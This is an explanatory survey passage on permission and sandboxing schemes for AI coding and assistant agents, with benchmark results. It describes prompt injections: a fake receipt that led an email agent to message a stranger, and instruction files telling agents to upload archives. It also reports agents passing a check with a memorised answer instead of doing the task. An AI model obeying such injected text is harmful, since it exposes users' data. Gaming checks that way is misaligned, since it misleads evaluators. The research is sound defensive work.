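Zhong and colleagues also tested what happens when a routine command does harm that its name doesn't suggest. They built 11 small projects and asked the agent to do ordinary jobs in them, such as cleaning up build files or running a formatter. In each project, the command also deleted or overwrote files it should have left alone. The harmful code was in a script the agent could easily read in three projects, behind a chain of scripts in five, and inside compiled programs with no source code in the other three.

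| Set-up | Agent undid the damage | Damage held for the user's review | User asked before the command ran | Damage reached the real files | Command didn't run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Codex | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 |

The researchers didn't tell the agent to look for damage in the list of changes that YoloFS shows it. After running the formatter, the agent noticed that two documents had disappeared and two source files had changed. It returned to the earlier snapshot, read the script and concluded that it wasn't a legitimate formatter.

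In the three cases the agent didn't correct, the damage looked like part of the job. A deployment script copied the source code elsewhere and deleted the original folder, and the agent took this for normal deployment. An installer replaced the project's settings and its `.env` file with defaults. A tool for fixing settings files reset them, and the agent accepted the result as a repair.

YoloFS kept the original files in all three cases, so a user could still have rejected the changes. But no user took part, so the test can't show how many people would notice a reset `.env` file in a list of changes. There is a similar gap in the result for Codex, which asked for permission to run every command outside its sandbox. The prompt showed only the command, so the researchers didn't count this as preventing the harm.

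These results are evidence for staging and snapshots, not for progressive permission. All the damaged files were in the project, where YoloFS lets the agent change files without asking. If YoloFS had checked permissions but written changes straight to the disk, all 11 commands would have damaged files. A harness with blanket access, staging and snapshots could give the same protection in these tasks.

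The projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file stood out. An agent might overlook the same deletion among hundreds of changes in a large build. Unlike Wu and colleagues' test of Caper, this test also had no harmless versions of the commands, so it doesn't show how often the agent would undo changes the user wanted. The 112 routine tasks give some reassurance, because many required the agent to delete or overwrite files and it almost always succeeded.

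### How much YoloFS slows the computer

YoloFS adds little delay. When Zhong and colleagues read and wrote a one-gigabyte file, YoloFS stayed within 2% of the speed of Ext4, the ordinary Linux filesystem underneath it. OverlayFS, a part of Linux that can also keep changes separate from the original files, was up to 23% slower than Ext4. BranchFS, a research filesystem for agents, was up to 93% slower.

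The number of snapshots made no difference to YoloFS's speed in ordinary file operations, while OverlayFS stopped working at about 50 snapshots. Some operations, such as renaming a staged file, were faster on YoloFS than on Ext4 because YoloFS keeps its record of staged changes in memory.

In a longer test based on real Linux kernel work, the researchers built the kernel, applied a series of patches, and rebuilt it after each one. YoloFS was about as fast as Ext4 until the end, when it took another 3.5 seconds to apply more than 100,000 files to the disk. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS.

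Nobody timed users answering YoloFS's questions or reviewing its changes, so the largest part of the delay it causes is unknown. If Ana takes ten seconds to answer one question about her package cache, she delays the build more than the filesystem does in the whole kernel test.

### What refusals cost the agent

The driver in the YoloFS tests never refused anything. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, studied agents that meet refusals and have nobody to ask for more access, much as an agent under YoloFS does when Ana has gone to bed. Their test, Boundary-Bench, adds limits to Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They ran 12 models, each in a fixed harness, three times per task at three levels:

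- Open: the agent has administrator rights, can write anywhere and can connect to any site.
- Ordinary user: the agent loses its administrator rights.
- Strict: the agent also can't write outside a few folders or connect to sites that aren't on a fixed list, which covers 205 domains plus the services the harness itself needs.

The operating system enforces the limits, and the agents learn of them only from error messages. At the strict level, every model completed fewer tasks and cost more to run, but the size of these changes varied widely between models.

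| Model | Success, open | Success, strict | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 74.2% | +29% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 74.9% | +167% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 55.1% | +21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 53.9% | +16% |

Under limits, Grok 4.5's success rate fell by 7.1 percentage points, the smallest drop among the 12 models, but its cost rose the most. A comparison of success alone would therefore rank it as the model least affected by limits.

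Seven tasks were impossible at the strict level because they required something the rules forbid. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Most of that drop came from losing administrator rights, which alone reduced success to 66.9%. An agent on a personal computer usually runs without those rights anyway, so the further loss of 1.8 points is a better estimate of how much limits on files and networks would reduce the success of Ana's agent. The effect on running costs could be larger. Grok 4.5 cost $52 to run on the 82 tasks as an ordinary user and $76 at the strict level.

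Agents rarely gave up when they met a limit. The share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. To see what the agents were doing, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks at both the open and strict levels. A typical run cost roughly three times as much at the strict level, almost entirely because the agent built workarounds, such as compiling a tool from source when it couldn't install it normally. Asking the user one question could avoid that work, if the user is available and the access is safe to give.

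The losses were also fairly predictable from whether the benchmark's own solution still worked at the strict level. It did for 50 of the 82 tasks, and average success on those fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be chance. The researchers had to write new solutions for the other 32, where success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Someone choosing a starting grant could likewise run a known solution under the proposed limits before giving the task to an agent.

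File limits caused relatively few of the refusals. Of 2,051 strict runs with complete records, 500 had a network refusal, 283 had a refusal over administrator rights, and 158 had a file refusal. Agents that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 network refusals per run, many of them for a site that had already refused them. Agents that couldn't write to a file were refused once and didn't try that write again.

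However, even at its strict level, Boundary-Bench lets agents read any file they could read as an ordinary user, so it does not test the read limits that matter most for protecting secrets. Its file figures show how much preventing file changes hinders agents, not how much closing Ana's home folder or protecting her SSH key would. The benchmark also does not measure how many attacks the limits would stop.

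Davidovich and colleagues found that a benchmark can fail runs that succeeded. In one task, no agent passed at the strict level because the benchmark checked for a program in a folder where the agents couldn't write. Many had installed it elsewhere. When they changed the check to accept that, 80.6% of the runs passed.

### Counting access that the task didn't need

Boundary-Bench measures the effect of too little access. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, measure the opposite, which they call exposure. At each step of a task, they count the permissions that the agent holds but doesn't need for that step, and then add up the counts:

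```
exposure = Σ (number of permissions held at a step but not needed at it)
           summed over all steps
```

In the simplest example, Ana's assistant reads her bank record, writes to a spreadsheet, and then sends an email. Each step needs a different permission.

| How the agent gets access | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total exposure | Part left over from earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
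| Everything the task needs, at the start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Each permission when needed, then kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Each permission when needed, then withdrawn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Granting each permission only when the agent needs it halves the exposure, because the agent can't send email while it is still reading the bank record. It doesn't reduce the exposure from permissions that remain after the agent has finished using them. Progressive permission with saved rules works like the middle row, so by this measure it prevents access from being granted too early but not from lasting too long.

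Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in 12 simulated workflows for storage, communication and cloud services. Average exposure was 117.3 with full access, 26 with all the permissions the task needs, 13 with permissions kept after use, and zero with permissions withdrawn after each step. Leftover exposure made up 13 of the total in every case except the last. These numbers follow directly from the workflows' design, in which every step needs one new permission and no step repeats. The figure for full access also depends on how many permissions the simulation included.

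A small model, Qwen2 7B, then handled a simulated email task. After sending the approved message, the agent received a fake delivery receipt containing an instruction to send another to a stranger. The second message went out in all nine runs in which the agent had kept its permission to send, and in none of the three in which the permission had ended. The agent still completed all the required steps in those three runs. The test covered only one task and one model, but it illustrates how leftover access can let an agent carry out an injected instruction.

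Calculating exposure requires knowing which permissions each step needs. Yu and colleagues wrote that list themselves, and AuthBench uses lists that people have reviewed. Many real tasks can be done with more than one minimal set of permissions, as with Ana's bank record and her receipts. Xu recommends that benchmarks report whether an agent's grant is minimal and which of the possible minimal grants it holds. A simple count of file permissions also ignores how much each one covers.

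### Testing a permission by removing it

*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an experiment instead of an answer key to determine which permissions a task needs. If an agent can finish the task without a permission, the task didn't need it. The paper uses this test to find malicious instructions in files such as `AGENTS.md`, which tell coding agents how to work on a project.

In their main example, a developer asks the agent to rename a function, and the instruction file tells it to upload an archive to a stranger's server first. Aletheia tests the file in four steps:

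1. A language model lists the permissions that the instructions call for. Here they are reading the archive, running the transfer program and connecting to the server.
2. The agent does the task in a sandbox with all of those permissions, and ordinary software tests check the result.
3. The agent does the task again from the same starting point, once for each permission, with only that permission missing. The upload instruction stays in the file, so the agent still sees it.
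4. Aletheia compares each restricted run with the full one.

It calls a permission *p* unneeded only if three conditions hold:

```
unneeded(p) = the full run passes the tests
              and the run without p passes the same tests
              and removing p took away some real access
```

The agent can rename the function without connecting to the server, so Aletheia flags the file as suspicious. Testing *n* permissions takes *n* + 1 runs. In the evaluation, Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious files and three of 85 ordinary ones. A full check of an ordinary file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average.

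The evaluation paired every file with the same small task, renaming a function. This makes the malicious requests easy to expose, because renaming never requires an upload. An ordinary file that explains how to publish a new version might fail the test for the same reason, even though the developer will need that access later. An ordinary file that requests only access the agent already has can't trigger an alarm, which may partly explain the low false-alarm rate.

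The third condition deals with overlapping permissions. Suppose Ana removes permission for one receipt but leaves `~/trains/` open. The agent can still read the receipt, so a successful read proves nothing about the removal. Aletheia compares what the sandbox allows before and after the removal and discards any test in which this didn't change.

The removal test is harder to use when one permission can substitute for another. Suppose Ana asks for her yearly train spending and lets the agent read both her bank record and her receipts. Either one is enough, so the test would mark both as unneeded, yet removing both would make the task impossible. Shi and colleagues give a similar example with two editing programs and warn against combining results from separate tests. To find a smaller set that works, a tester has to remove several permissions together and run the task again.

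A failed run doesn't prove that the task needed the missing permission. The agent may have chosen a bad plan or run out of time, and agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Aletheia draws no conclusion from a failure, but someone using the method to set permissions might be tempted to draw one. Repeating each run would help but would cost more.

A passing run can also mislead if the check is weak. One Boundary-Bench task asks the agent to download a dataset and count the tokens in it, and the strict level blocks the download. Thirteen runs still passed by submitting the exact number that the check required, perhaps because the answer was in the models' training data. A removal test would wrongly classify the dataset as unnecessary for the task.

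Ana could use the same method on her saved rules. If the assistant still gets the right train total with `~/Downloads/` closed, that job doesn't need the folder. She would have to repeat the test for her other jobs before removing the rule. She would also have to run it on copies so the assistant didn't send the same email twice.

### The four schemes side by side

No test ran all four schemes on the same tasks, so figures in the same row of the table below are comparable only if they come from the same source. "None" means that the answer follows from the scheme's design rather than from a test.

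The success figures from Ji and colleagues are low because the requests were deliberately vague and the figures count only tasks that the agent finished safely. In Yan's study, the model passed doubtful actions to a person instead of blocking them. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. However, those users chose the mode themselves, and the number of pull requests doesn't measure whether the work was correct.

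| Measure | Blanket access | Per-action prompts | Model review | Progressive permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Ji and colleagues: 29.7% | Zhong and colleagues: 98% | Ji and colleagues: 32.8% | Zhong and colleagues: 99% |
| Questions per task | None | Zhong and colleagues: 0.9 | OpenAI: about 200 times fewer stops than manual approval | Zhong and colleagues: 0.4, without the final review |
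| User's time on permissions | None | Yan: 142 seconds for 18 actions | Yan: 120 seconds for 18 actions | Not tested |
| Access granted but not needed | Yu and colleagues: exposure of 117.3 in a simulation | Not tested | Not tested | Yu and colleagues: 13 in the same simulation if access never ends; not tested for files |
| Harmful actions stopped | None | Anthropic: 13.6% of dangerous commands | Anthropic: 89% of dangerous commands | Not tested |
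| Needed actions refused | None | Yan: 5.9% | Yan: 3.1% | Not tested |
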